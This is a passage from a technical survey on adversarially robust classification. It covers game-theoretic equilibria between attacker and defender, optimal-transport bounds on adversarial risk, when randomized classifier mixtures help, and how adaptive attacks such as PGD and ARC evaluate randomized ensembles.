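The Gaussian equilibrium does not come from symmetry, and equilibria exist more generally. To see why, suppose two points of opposite classes are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The attacker can move both to their midpoint. Any deterministic classifier gives the midpoint a single label, so it misclassifies one of them.

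With finitely many equally likely points, the attacker wants as many such pairs as possible without using a point twice. Suppose class $-1$ has points at 0 and 2, class $+1$ has points at 1 and 5, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The point at 1 can pair with either 0 or 2, but not both, so the attacker can force one error in four. The defender can limit the attacker to that one error by predicting $+1$ only above 3.5, which misclassifies only the point at 1.

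This agreement holds in general. A classifier can protect a set of points exactly when no two points from opposite classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so the defender has to give up at least one point of every close pair. König's theorem for bipartite graphs implies that the smallest number of points the defender can give up equals the largest number of close pairs that share no points, so the duality gap is zero.

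For continuous distributions, optimal transport takes over the counting. It studies the cheapest way to match one distribution to another, given a cost for each pair of points. Here a pair costs 0 if its points are within $2\varepsilon$ and 1 otherwise. If $p_-$ and $p_+$ are the distributions of two equally common classes, the lowest possible cost is

$$D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)=\min_{\pi}\;\Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\big],$$

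where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching $p_-$ to $p_+$. The lowest adversarial risk of any classifier is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_-,p_+)\big).$$

In the Gaussian example, the attacker can match 62% of the probability within a distance of 1. The remaining 38% is the transport cost, and the error is half of the matched 62%, or 31%. With $\varepsilon=0$, the same formula gives the clean error of 16%.

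*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) derives optimal matchings and classifiers for normal and other one-dimensional distributions, and calculates the resulting limits on adversarial risk for several real datasets. Pydi and Jog's later paper extends the formula to classes of unequal size, where the attacker chooses which part of the larger class to match with the smaller one.

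The 2022 theorem of Pydi and Jog goes further and gives a pure equilibrium in ordinary Euclidean space, for any norm and any two class distributions. The defender may use any measurable decision region, and the attacker may split the probability at one point among several destinations. The proof uses the largest probability that the attacker can place in a region $A$, written $v(A)$. For any regions $A$ and $B$,

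$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

In 1973, Huber and Strassen based a theory of robust statistical tests on inequalities of this kind. Pydi and Jog use this theory to obtain a pair of worst-case distributions and a classifier that is optimal against them.

Their result is weaker in more general spaces. If every two points have a midpoint, the duality gap is zero, but the defender may have no optimal region, only regions whose payoffs come arbitrarily close to the value of the game. The midpoint condition gives the attacker a place to which it can move both points of a pair.

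The argument can fail with three classes. If one point of each class lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle with side $1.9\varepsilon$, the attacker can move any two points to the same location, but not all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, so its worst-case error is $2/3$. If the attacker moves first, it can force an error of $1/2$ by splitting each point's probability equally between the midpoints of the two sides that meet there. It can do no better, because at most two classes can meet at any location and a defender who knows the attack can pick the likelier one. This gap of $1/6$ rules out an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier. Pydi and Jog leave open how far their equilibrium results extend beyond two classes.

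### The existence of an optimal robust classifier

There may be no classifier that attains the lowest adversarial risk, even if a sequence of classifiers approaches it. Without an attacker, the best classifier simply predicts the likelier label at each $x$. An attacker makes the loss at $x$ depend on the predictions in the whole $\varepsilon$-ball around it, so the defender can no longer optimize one point at a time.

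Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that the minimum risk is attained in Euclidean space if at least one class has a probability density. They take a sequence of regions whose risk approaches the minimum, expand each region by $\varepsilon$, and extract a subsequence of the expanded regions that converges except on a set of zero volume. The density condition ensures that this set has zero probability for one of the classes, and a standard inequality for limits then gives a region that attains the minimum. The extended version corrects the NeurIPS version, which omitted the density condition and misstated two theorems.

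In their proof, Awasthi and colleagues also show that removing slivers too thin to contain an $\varepsilon$-ball from the positive region never raises the adversarial risk, so an optimal classifier does not need them. The relabeled strips in the Gaussian example are only 0.5 wide, too thin to contain a ball of width 1. Returning the strip between $-0.5$ and 0 to class $-1$ lowers the worst-case error from 0.50 to 0.33.

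Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, explain the preference for simple boundaries with an identity. If $A$ is the region where the classifier predicts $+1$, then

$$\text{adversarial risk}(A)=\text{clean risk}(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A).$$

The last term is the probability that an example is correctly classified but lies within $\varepsilon$ of the other side. Dividing it by $\varepsilon$ gives $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$, a kind of boundary length weighted more heavily where data are dense. For the Gaussian threshold, the term adds 0.15 to the clean error of 0.16. A boundary that winds through dense regions makes the term large, even if it fits the clean data well.

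The identity also leads to a convex problem over soft classifiers, which predict $+1$ with probability $u(x)$. The adversarial risk of $u$ is the average risk of the hard classifiers that predict $+1$ when $u(x)\ge t$, with $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At least one threshold must do at least as well as the average, so a soft solution yields an equally good hard one. Bungert and colleagues use this relaxation in their analysis and prove that an optimal classifier exists under technical conditions on the space and the data. Their setting includes non-Euclidean metric spaces, and their attacker can move a point by any distance strictly less than $\varepsilon$.

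Frank and Niles-Weed (2024) proved existence and minimax theorems for surrogate losses in binary classification. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) examines when minimizing a convex surrogate also minimizes the adversarial risk.

### Does a missing equilibrium rule out a perfect defense?

Pinot and colleagues conclude from their non-existence theorem that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defense. They argue that once a classifier has learned to resist an attack $\phi$, a different attack will be optimal against it. They also conclude that no deterministic classifier is more robust than all others against every attack.

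The Gaussian example contradicts this if robustness means worst-case performance. Under the mass penalty, the attacker's best payoff against a classifier $h$ is

$$\lambda\,R(h)+(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{adv}}(h),$$

where $R(h)$ is the clean error and $R_{\text{adv}}(h)$ is the adversarial risk without a penalty. The threshold 0 minimizes both terms, so it is a min-max solution for every $\lambda$. It has the best worst case of all deterministic classifiers even though the game has no pure equilibrium. A new attack does not threaten this guarantee, since the guarantee already covers every attack within $\varepsilon$.

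Adversarial training seeks a solution of this kind. It does not need one attack to stay optimal, because it computes a new attack on each updated classifier. If a perfect defense means zero error under every attack, the data can make one impossible. Pydi and Jog note that zero adversarial risk requires the two classes to be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. Overlapping Gaussians do not meet this condition, with or without a penalty.

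Pinot and colleagues are right that resistance to one fixed attack is not enough. When no equilibrium exists, a randomized classifier may do better, so they propose a mixture of two networks. In the Gaussian example with the mass penalty, however, randomizing can lower the defender's worst case by at most $0.85\lambda$, because the attacker can secure $0.31-\lambda$ against any classifier by shifting every point.

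They further infer that the duality gap must be positive whenever no pure equilibrium exists, and therefore that an attack designed for unknown classifiers is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. This inference needs an extra step, because an equilibrium can also fail to exist when one player has no optimal strategy, and in that case the gap may be zero.

### Restricted classifiers and the scope of each theorem

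Neural networks of a fixed architecture cannot produce every decision region, so the theorem of Pydi and Jog gives only a lower bound on their adversarial risk. An example from Meunier and colleagues shows that restricting the classifiers can remove the equilibrium. Half of the probability is at 0 with label $-1$, and the other half is split between $-1$ and 1 with label $+1$. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one predicting $+1$ only below $-0.5$ and the other only above $0.5$. Each has a worst-case error of 1, but a defender who sees the attack first can keep the error to $3/4$, which leaves a gap of $1/4$. If the defender could use any classifier, always predicting $-1$ would limit the error to $1/2$. The attacker can force an error of $1/2$ by moving every point to 0, so these two strategies form an equilibrium and the gap vanishes.

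Some restricted games do have equilibria, including the linear game of Balcan and colleagues. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) study a fixed binary classifier with a locally linear decision boundary, and let the defender add its own perturbation to the input before classification. A gradient attack and the randomized smoothing defense, which adds random noise to the input, form a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on local linearity, since a curved boundary would not give the attacker a single best direction.

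The table shows that the theorems concern different games. Pydi and Jog say that Pinot and colleagues replace the limit $\varepsilon$ with a penalty, but the game Pinot and colleagues study keeps the limit and adds the penalty.

| Result | Penalty on attacks | Classifiers | Classes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Mass or norm | Signs of continuous functions | 2 | No pure equilibrium, apart from constant classifiers |
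| Pydi and Jog | None | Any measurable region in Euclidean space | 2 | Pure equilibrium |
| Awasthi and colleagues | None | Any measurable region, if one class has a density | 2 | Optimal classifier exists |
| Bungert and colleagues | None | Any measurable region, under technical conditions | 2 | Optimal classifier exists |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | None | Real-valued functions with a surrogate loss | 2 | Minimax theorem |
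| Pal and Vidal | None | Fixed and locally linear, with perturbations added by the defender | 2 | Equilibrium with a randomized defense |
| Meunier and colleagues | None | Random choice from a parametric family | Any number | Zero duality gap and approximate mixed equilibria |

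## Randomized classifiers and mixed equilibria

A defender who has no good deterministic classifier can choose among several at random. Meunier and colleagues prove that randomizing closes the duality gap for almost any set of classifiers, provided the attacker can randomize too. The defender's gain depends on the classifiers available, the number of classes, and whether the attacker must act before the random draw.

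### Random choices by both players

The defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over the parameters $\theta$ and draws a new $\theta$ for each prediction. The attacker may move a point at random, for instance left or right with equal probability, as long as every possible destination is within $\varepsilon$. Each such attack turns the data distribution $P$ into a perturbed distribution $Q$, and $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is the set of all distributions the attacker can produce. The theorem states that

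$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}[L(\theta,x,y)]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\inf_{\mu}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}[L(\theta,x,y)].$$

The proof uses the convexity and compactness of $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$. The set is convex because the attacker can combine any two attacks by tossing a coin for each point. It is compact because points move only a limited distance, so every sequence of attacks has a subsequence that converges to an allowed attack. Since the expected loss is linear in $\mu$ and in $Q$, Ky Fan's minimax theorem gives the equality.

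The loss must lie between 0 and a fixed bound $M$ and be upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that its value can jump up at a limit point but not down. The error indicator qualifies if the classifier's score is continuous in the input and a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so it qualifies only if it is capped.

The attacker needs to randomize only when it moves first. If it already knows $\mu$, it does just as well by moving each point to a single worst location. A defender who already knows $Q$ also gains nothing by randomizing. The amount by which randomization lowers the adversarial risk of a defender who moves first therefore equals the duality gap of the game with deterministic classifiers. Pydi and Jog show that this gap is zero for two classes and unrestricted decision regions, so randomization does not lower the risk in that setting.

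The attacker always has an optimal strategy in this game, but the defender may not, since the loss can keep falling as the weights grow. Suppose the only example is $x=1$ with label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The defender can choose any weight $w>0$, with loss $1/(1+e^{wx})$. The worst-case loss $1/(1+e^{w/2})$ approaches zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it, even with a mixture of weights, so no exact equilibrium exists. But $w=10$ brings the loss down to 0.007, so it is part of an approximate equilibrium.

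An exact equilibrium exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in $\theta$. The error indicator is usually not lower semicontinuous, because a score of zero counts as a mistake even when nearby parameters classify the example correctly. An exact equilibrium always exists if the set of classifiers is finite.

### Finding the best mixture

In the three-point example of Meunier and colleagues, half of the probability is at 0 with label $-1$, and the points at $-1$ and 1 have label $+1$. The classifier $f_1$ predicts $+1$ only below $-0.5$, and the classifier $f_2$ predicts $+1$ only above $0.5$. Each has an adversarial risk of 1.

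If the defender picks either classifier with probability $1/2$, moving the point at 0 to $-1$ fools only $f_1$, and moving it to 1 fools only $f_2$. Either move works half of the time. The positive points remain vulnerable because both classifiers predict $-1$ at 0. The adversarial risk of the mixture is therefore

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac34.$$

In equilibrium, the attacker moves the positive points to 0 and moves the point at 0 to $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. Each classifier then errs $3/4$ of the time, so the defender cannot gain by changing the probability of using each one. If the attacker always moved the point at 0 to 1, the defender could use $f_1$ and reduce the error to $1/2$.

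Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms that find the best probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_L$ for $L$ fixed classifiers. One uses an oracle, a procedure that returns a nearly optimal attack against the current mixture. At each step, the algorithm computes every classifier's loss under that attack, lowers each probability in proportion to the loss, and projects the result back to a probability distribution. In the three-point example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, $f_1$ has an error of 1 and $f_2$ has an error of $1/2$ under the worst attack. A step of size 0.1 changes the probabilities to 0.775 and 0.225, and the adversarial risk falls from 0.9 to 0.8875.

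After $T$ steps, the best mixture found is within

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum, where $\delta$ bounds the oracle's error. For two classifiers, a loss of at most 1 and a perfect oracle, a guarantee of 0.01 takes 80,000 steps. The oracle is the larger obstacle, because finding the best attack is usually NP-hard.

The other algorithm avoids the oracle by sampling $m$ random points $u_1,\dots,u_m$ from the threat set around each example and replacing the maximum loss with

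$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\exp\Big(\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=1}^L\lambda_kL(\theta_k,u_j,y)\Big)\Big).$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the highest losses dominate, so the expression approximates the maximum loss. The expression is smooth and convex in the probabilities, and an accelerated gradient method converges at a rate of $1/T^2$. However, the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$, which is about 22,000 for $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this factor but moves the objective further from the true worst case. The bound on the smoothing error also grows when the damaging perturbations fill only a small part of the threat set.

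Both algorithms leave the classifiers unchanged. To train a mixture of neural networks, Meunier and colleagues alternate between updating the networks on PGD attacks against the whole mixture and updating the probabilities. This heuristic has no convergence guarantee, but the resulting mixture slightly outperformed a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

### When a mixture beats its members

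Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact condition for a mixture to help. They define the matching penny gap of an example as

$$\pi(x,y)=\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big[\text{some }\delta\in S\text{ fools }h\big]-\max_{\delta\in S}\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big[\delta\text{ fools }h\big].$$

The gap is positive when the attacker can fool several classifiers separately but cannot fool all of them with the same perturbation. The adversarial risk of the mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the expected gap:

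$$R_{\text{adv}}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R_{\text{adv}}(h)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}[\pi(x,y)].$$

In the three-point example, the gap is $1/2$ for the point at 0 and zero for the others. Its expected value is $1/4$, so the risk falls from 1 to $3/4$.

A mixture beats its best member only if its expected gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the best member's risk. Suppose two classifiers have adversarial risks of 0.40 and 0.50. Some mixture of them beats the better one exactly when the attacker can fool both, but not with the same perturbation, on more than 10% of the data. In that case, the best mixture weights the two equally.

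Mixing can help even if the defender can already choose any linear classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct a four-point dataset on which no linear classifier has an adversarial risk below $1/3$ but an even mixture of two reaches $1/4$. In a more extreme example, a single data point with label $+1$ lies at the center of a disk of radius $\varepsilon$, and each available classifier errs only on a half-plane that touches the disk at one point. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the data point to the point where its half-plane touches the disk. If the defender chooses the direction of the half-plane uniformly at random, any particular move succeeds with probability zero, so the adversarial risk falls from 1 to 0.

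At the other extreme, mixing classifiers with parallel boundaries never helps. If one classifier's decision region lies inside another's, the perturbation that fools the classifier that is harder to fool also fools the other, so the matching penny gap is zero.

### Two classes do not require randomness

Always predicting $+1$ would also give a risk of 0 in the disk example. In the three-point example, always predicting $-1$ gives a risk of $1/2$, which is lower than the risk of the optimal mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomized binary classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well.

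Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier predicts $+1$ at $x$. As in the convex relaxation of Bungert and colleagues, the defender can replace the randomized classifier with one that predicts $+1$ when $h(x)>t$, for some threshold $t$ whose risk is no higher than the average over thresholds. That average equals the risk of the randomized classifier because the matching penny gap is zero. The gap is zero because the positive regions for different thresholds are nested, so for a positive example, the perturbation that minimizes $h$ fools every threshold classifier that any perturbation can fool.

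The even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ yields only two threshold classifiers. For $t$ below $1/2$, the classifier predicts $+1$ wherever $f_1$ or $f_2$ does, and its risk is 1. For larger $t$, it always predicts $-1$ because $f_1$ and $f_2$ never both predict $+1$, and its risk is $1/2$. The average of these two risks is $3/4$, which is the risk of the mixture.

The deterministic classifier may come from a larger class than the members of the mixture. For a mixture of $M$ classifiers, it is a weighted vote, and if the classifiers have equal probabilities, there are only $M$ such votes to consider. If the randomized classifier adds noise to the input, the deterministic one is a form of randomized smoothing. It computes how often the noisy input receives the label $+1$ and compares this frequency with a threshold, which may differ from the usual $1/2$.

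Randomizing over finitely many classifiers cannot help if the set of available decision regions contains the union and intersection of any two of its members. The set of half-planes lacks this property, which is why mixtures can help linear classifiers. For neural networks, a vote among $M$ networks takes more computation than randomizing over them, because the vote runs all $M$ networks on each input and the randomized classifier runs just one.

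### Three or more classes

The threshold argument requires a single number $h(x)$ to describe the prediction, but with three classes the prediction has two free numbers. An equilateral triangle with side $1.9\varepsilon$ and one point of each class at its corners illustrates the difference. The best deterministic risk is $2/3$ because the $\varepsilon$-balls around any two points overlap.

The defender can also mix two classifiers. The first predicts $A$ where the balls around $A$ and $B$ overlap, $B$ where those around $B$ and $C$ overlap, and $C$ where those around $C$ and $A$ overlap. The second predicts the other class in each overlap. The attacker can fool either classifier on every point, so each has a risk of 1. But no single perturbation of a point fools both classifiers, so the even mixture has a risk of $1/2$, lower than that of any deterministic classifier.

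This is the best possible, because an attacker who moves first can also force an error of $1/2$. The advantage depends on the size of the perturbations:

| Side of the triangle | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 |
| More than $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$, up to $2\varepsilon$ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Up to $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$ | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the attacker can move all three points to the center, where no classifier can do better than a random guess.

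Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extend this analysis to any finite set of points. Let $\omega_i$ be the probability of point $i$ and $q_i$ the probability with which the classifier labels it correctly under the worst perturbation. If the attacker can move a group of points from different classes to one location, their values of $q_i$ can add up to at most 1, since the label probabilities at that location add up to 1. The best randomized accuracy is the solution of

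$$\max_{q}\sum_i\omega_iq_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every such group }e,\quad 0\le q_i\le1.$$

Any $q$ that satisfies these constraints corresponds to a classifier. At each location, the defender gives each class a probability equal to the largest $q_i$ among that class's points within $\varepsilon$, and assigns any remaining probability arbitrarily. The randomized problem is therefore a linear program. Requiring the classifier to be deterministic restricts every $q_i$ to 0 or 1, which turns the problem into an integer program called set packing.

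Randomization is useful for some choice of the probabilities $\omega_i$ exactly when the set of points contains at least one of two patterns. The first is a group of points, like the triangle, in which every pair can meet but the whole group cannot. The second occurs in the graph that connects every pair of points from different classes at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. It is either an odd cycle of at least five points with no other edges between them, or the complement of such a cycle, which connects exactly the pairs that the cycle does not.

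A ring of five equally likely points is the simplest case. A deterministic classifier can protect two points that are not neighbors, for a risk of $3/5$, while a randomized one can protect each point with probability $1/2$, which lowers the risk to $1/2$. Such a ring cannot occur with two classes, because neighbors must belong to opposite classes and five points cannot alternate between two classes around a ring.

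Which patterns can occur also depends on the norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is common for images, the balls are boxes, and if every pair of boxes overlaps, all of them share a point. The triangle pattern is therefore impossible, but the odd ring and its complement can still occur.

The advantage of randomization can be large when there are many classes. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely points, one per class, where point $i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt2$ in the Euclidean norm, an adversary can move any two points to the same location, but no three. The best deterministic classifier has risk $1-1/K$ and the best randomized classifier has risk $1/2$, so with 10 classes the risks are 0.9 and 0.5. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct examples for other norms, including $\ell_\infty$, in which the difference approaches $1/2$.

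The gap between the best randomized and the best deterministic accuracy under attack cannot exceed $1/2$. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the randomized classifier labels point $i$ correctly under attack. If two points with different labels can be perturbed to the same input, they cannot both have $q_i > 1/2$, so a single deterministic classifier can protect every point with $q_i > 1/2$. If these points have total probability $w$, the randomized accuracy is at most $w+(1-w)/2$ and the best deterministic accuracy is at least $w$, so the gap is at most $(1-w)/2$.

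These datasets are artificial, so they don't show how often such patterns occur in real data. Deciding whether randomization lowers the risk by at least a given amount is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general test is unlikely to exist.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, describe the multiclass problem in terms of optimal transport. With two classes, the attacker looks for the best way to pair points of opposite classes. With $K$ classes, it can bring together up to $K$ points, one from each class, so the transport problem matches $K$ distributions at once. Solving this problem and its dual gives the optimal robust classifier and the optimal attack. They also give an early example of a three-class problem in which randomization helps.

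For finite datasets, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) uses a linear program whose dual describes a randomized attack. For the triangle, this attack splits each point between two midpoints.

### Attacks with different rewards

Even with two classes, the defender may need to randomize if the attacker cares about more than causing errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a defender who has to separate attackers from ordinary users. The attacker chooses a behavior $v$ from a finite list and receives a reward $R(v)$, minus a penalty if the defender flags it. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms. False alarms depend only on ordinary users and the classifier, so counting their penalty as a gain for the attacker makes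 the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's best responses. Both sides have finitely many strategies, so a mixed equilibrium exists.

Suppose half of all users are attackers, who choose between behaviors with rewards of 1 and 2. An attacker loses 2 if detected, and the defender loses 4 for each false alarm. Twenty percent of ordinary users also show the high-reward behavior. If the defender never flags anyone, attackers choose the high reward and the average loss per user is 1. If the defender always flags the high-reward behavior, attackers switch to the low reward and the average loss is 0.9, with 0.5 from attacks and 0.4 from false alarms. The other two deterministic rules lead to higher losses.

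Flagging the high-reward behavior half the time reduces the total loss to 0.7. Attackers then expect a payoff of 1 from either behavior. In equilibrium they choose the high-reward behavior 40% of the time, which makes the defender indifferent between flagging it and letting it pass. The binary theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues does not apply here, because the attacker's payoff depends on the behavior as well as the error. In the penalized game of Pinot and colleagues, the attacker's payoff also includes a term besides the error.

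Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender needs only classifiers that flag behaviors whose reward exceeds a threshold. The defender chooses each threshold with a probability mostly proportional to the increase in reward at that point. Attackers imitate the distribution of ordinary users, but only on the behaviors with the highest rewards. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds that the optimal defense randomizes over threshold classifiers. The set of these classifiers is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1, meaning that no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels from its classifiers.

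### Replacing the random draw with a vote

A defender can sometimes remove the randomness by fixing many random draws in advance and predicting the majority label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyzes this for classifiers that add noise to their inputs. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of allowed perturbations.

To see why, suppose a randomized classifier is correct with probability at least 0.6 at each of a million possible perturbations of an example. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority vote of $n$ independent draws is wrong at any given perturbation with probability at most $e^{-0.02n}$. About 920 draws therefore make the vote correct at all million perturbations with probability 99%. A hundred times as many perturbations would require only about 230 more draws. When the vote is correct everywhere in the threat set, an attacker who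 knows all of the draws still cannot make it wrong.

Voting requires the correct label to have probability above $1/2$. An example where its worst-case probability is 0.9 becomes safe, but one where it is 0.4 becomes a certain error. With enough draws, voting can at most roughly double the adversarial risk, because every example it misclassifies already had an error probability of at least $1/2$. In the triangle, the correct label has probability exactly $1/2$ under the worst perturbation, and no deterministic classifier can match the randomized one.

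### The timing of the random draw

The benefit of a mixture disappears if the attacker sees which classifier was drawn before choosing a perturbation. The attacker can then target that classifier, so the adversarial risk is the average risk of the members, which is never lower than the risk of the best one. The mixture in the triangle would have a risk of 1, worse than the deterministic $2/3$. For the mixture to help, the attacker may know the classifiers and their probabilities but must choose the perturbation without knowing the outcome of the draw. Drawing one classifier at deployment and using it for every input does not satisfy this condition if the attacker can inspect the system or learn the choice from queries.

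Another problem is that an attacker might make several independent attempts and need only one to succeed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note this, but they measure expected error on a single prediction. In the triangle, each attempt against the optimal mixture succeeds with probability $1/2$. With two attempts per example, the attacker succeeds $3/4$ of the time, compared with $2/3$ against the best deterministic classifier.

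## Randomized ensembles under adaptive attack

A randomized ensemble is a mixture of trained neural networks. The first impressive results for these ensembles relied on tests with an attack that often missed the most damaging perturbations.

### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues turned the idea of mixing classifiers into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). BAT first trains one network adversarially, then attacks that network on the training examples and trains a second network in the ordinary way on the perturbed examples. In their main experiments, the ensemble uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2.

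The method rests on a theorem about their two-class game, in which the attacker pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each point it moves. Let $h_1$ be any deterministic classifier with a decision boundary, and let $h_2$ be the defender's best response to the best attack on $h_1$. A mixture that uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ then limits the attacker to a lower payoff than $h_1$ alone does, provided that

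$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

In the Gaussian example, $h_1$ is the threshold 0, and the second classifier in the proof differs from it only by predicting $-1$ between 0 and 0.5. With $\lambda=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.8$, mixing the two lowers the attacker's best payoff from 0.264 to 0.239. Without a penalty, the same mixture raises the adversarial risk from 0.309 to 0.313. This is consistent with the theorem, because the permitted range of $\alpha$ shrinks to nothing as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

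The experiments used no penalty and had 10 or 100 classes, so the theorem does not predict their outcome. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, the BAT ensemble had an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 0.40 and 0.26.

Pinot and colleagues used an adaptive version of PGD, which they designed with knowledge of the defense. It averages the two networks' outputs, weighted by the probability of choosing each network, and follows the gradient of the resulting loss. They restarted it three times from random points and found that doubling the iterations to 200 made no difference. They also confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as $\varepsilon$ grew.

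### Checking the result by arithmetic

An attacker can always target only the first network. If that network has an accuracy of $r$ under attack, the ensemble's accuracy is then at most $0.8r+0.2$, even if the second network never errs. With $r=0.42$, this bound is 0.536, so the reported accuracy of 0.55 looks impossible.

But the 0.42 belongs to a different network. Pinot and colleagues compared two choices for the first member. The network with the best clean accuracy had 0.42 accuracy under attack, and the one with the best accuracy under attack had 0.46. The ensemble that reached 0.55 contains the second network, so its ceiling is 0.568 and the result passes this check. The fairer baseline is also 0.46, which reduces the reported gain from 13 points to 9.

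A stricter check uses the weakness of the second network, which never trains against attacks on itself. Suppose the attacker can fool it on every example. The attacker can then fool the first network on 54% of examples, leaving an accuracy of at most 0.2 there, and the second network on the other 46%, leaving at most 0.8. The ensemble's accuracy is therefore at most

$$0.54\times0.2+0.46\times0.8=0.476.$$

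The reported 0.55 is well above this, so if the second network is as weak as assumed, the adaptive attack must have missed many perturbations. Later experiments support that assumption. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained BAT ensembles on four datasets with two norms, and a stronger attack reduced the second network's accuracy to 0.00% in all eight cases.

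### Why the averaged loss misleads the attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the failure with linear classifiers $f_i(x)=w_i^\top x+b_i$, which the ensemble picks with probabilities $\alpha_i$. For a label $y=\pm1$, the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss is

$$g=-y\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i\,w_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that classifier $i$ assigns to the wrong label. At each step, PGD moves exactly as it would against a single linear classifier with weights $\sum_i\alpha_ip_iw_i$. That classifier may not be in the ensemble, and the best direction for fooling it may fool none of the actual members.

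The members' gradients can cancel. Suppose an ensemble picks $f_1(x)=1+x$ or $f_2(x)=1-x$ with equal probability, and the input $x=0$ has label $+1$. With $\varepsilon=2$, moving to $1.5$ makes $f_2$ misclassify and moving to $-1.5$ makes $f_1$ misclassify, so the accuracy under the best attack is 50%. But the two gradients at $x=0$ are equal and opposite, so PGD that starts there never moves, and the measured accuracy is 100%. Dbouk and Shanbhag use a cancellation of this kind to prove that adaptive PGD can miss an attack that exists.

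Exact cancellation is easy to escape, since PGD finds an attack in this example from any other starting point. A two-dimensional example shows a problem that is harder to escape. Let $f_1(x)=1-x_1$ and $f_2(x)=1-x_2$, again with equal probabilities and label $+1$, and let the attacker move the input $(0,0)$ by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2. Moving it 1.2 along either axis fools one classifier, but fooling both requires moving it more than 1.41.

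From the origin, PGD moves diagonally to about $(0.85,\,0.85)$, which fools neither classifier. This point has the highest average loss in the threat set, at 0.62, compared with 0.56 at the end of either axis. Even perfect optimization of the average loss would therefore give a measured accuracy of 100%, when the true accuracy is 50%.

More restarts and iterations cannot fix an attack that maximizes the wrong quantity, which is why the checks by Pinot and colleagues did not reveal the problem. On a BAT ensemble of two ResNet-20s (small image classifiers), Dbouk and Shanbhag measured an accuracy of 62.80% under adaptive PGD with one random start and 62.95% with ten. The extra starts can only increase the average loss, but they made the attack slightly less effective. Before BAT, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had noted that attacking the average of several classifiers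 can be arbitrarily ineffective.

### The ARC attack

The alternative of Dbouk and Shanbhag, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), targets the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For linear classifiers it works as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the input to the current member's decision boundary and the direction of the shortest path there.
2. Add enough of that direction to the existing perturbation to fool this member, if its boundary is less than $\varepsilon$ away, and rescale the result to length $\varepsilon$.
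3. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy, and go on to the next member.

In the two-dimensional example, the first step already moves the input 1.2 along one axis and reduces the accuracy to 50%.

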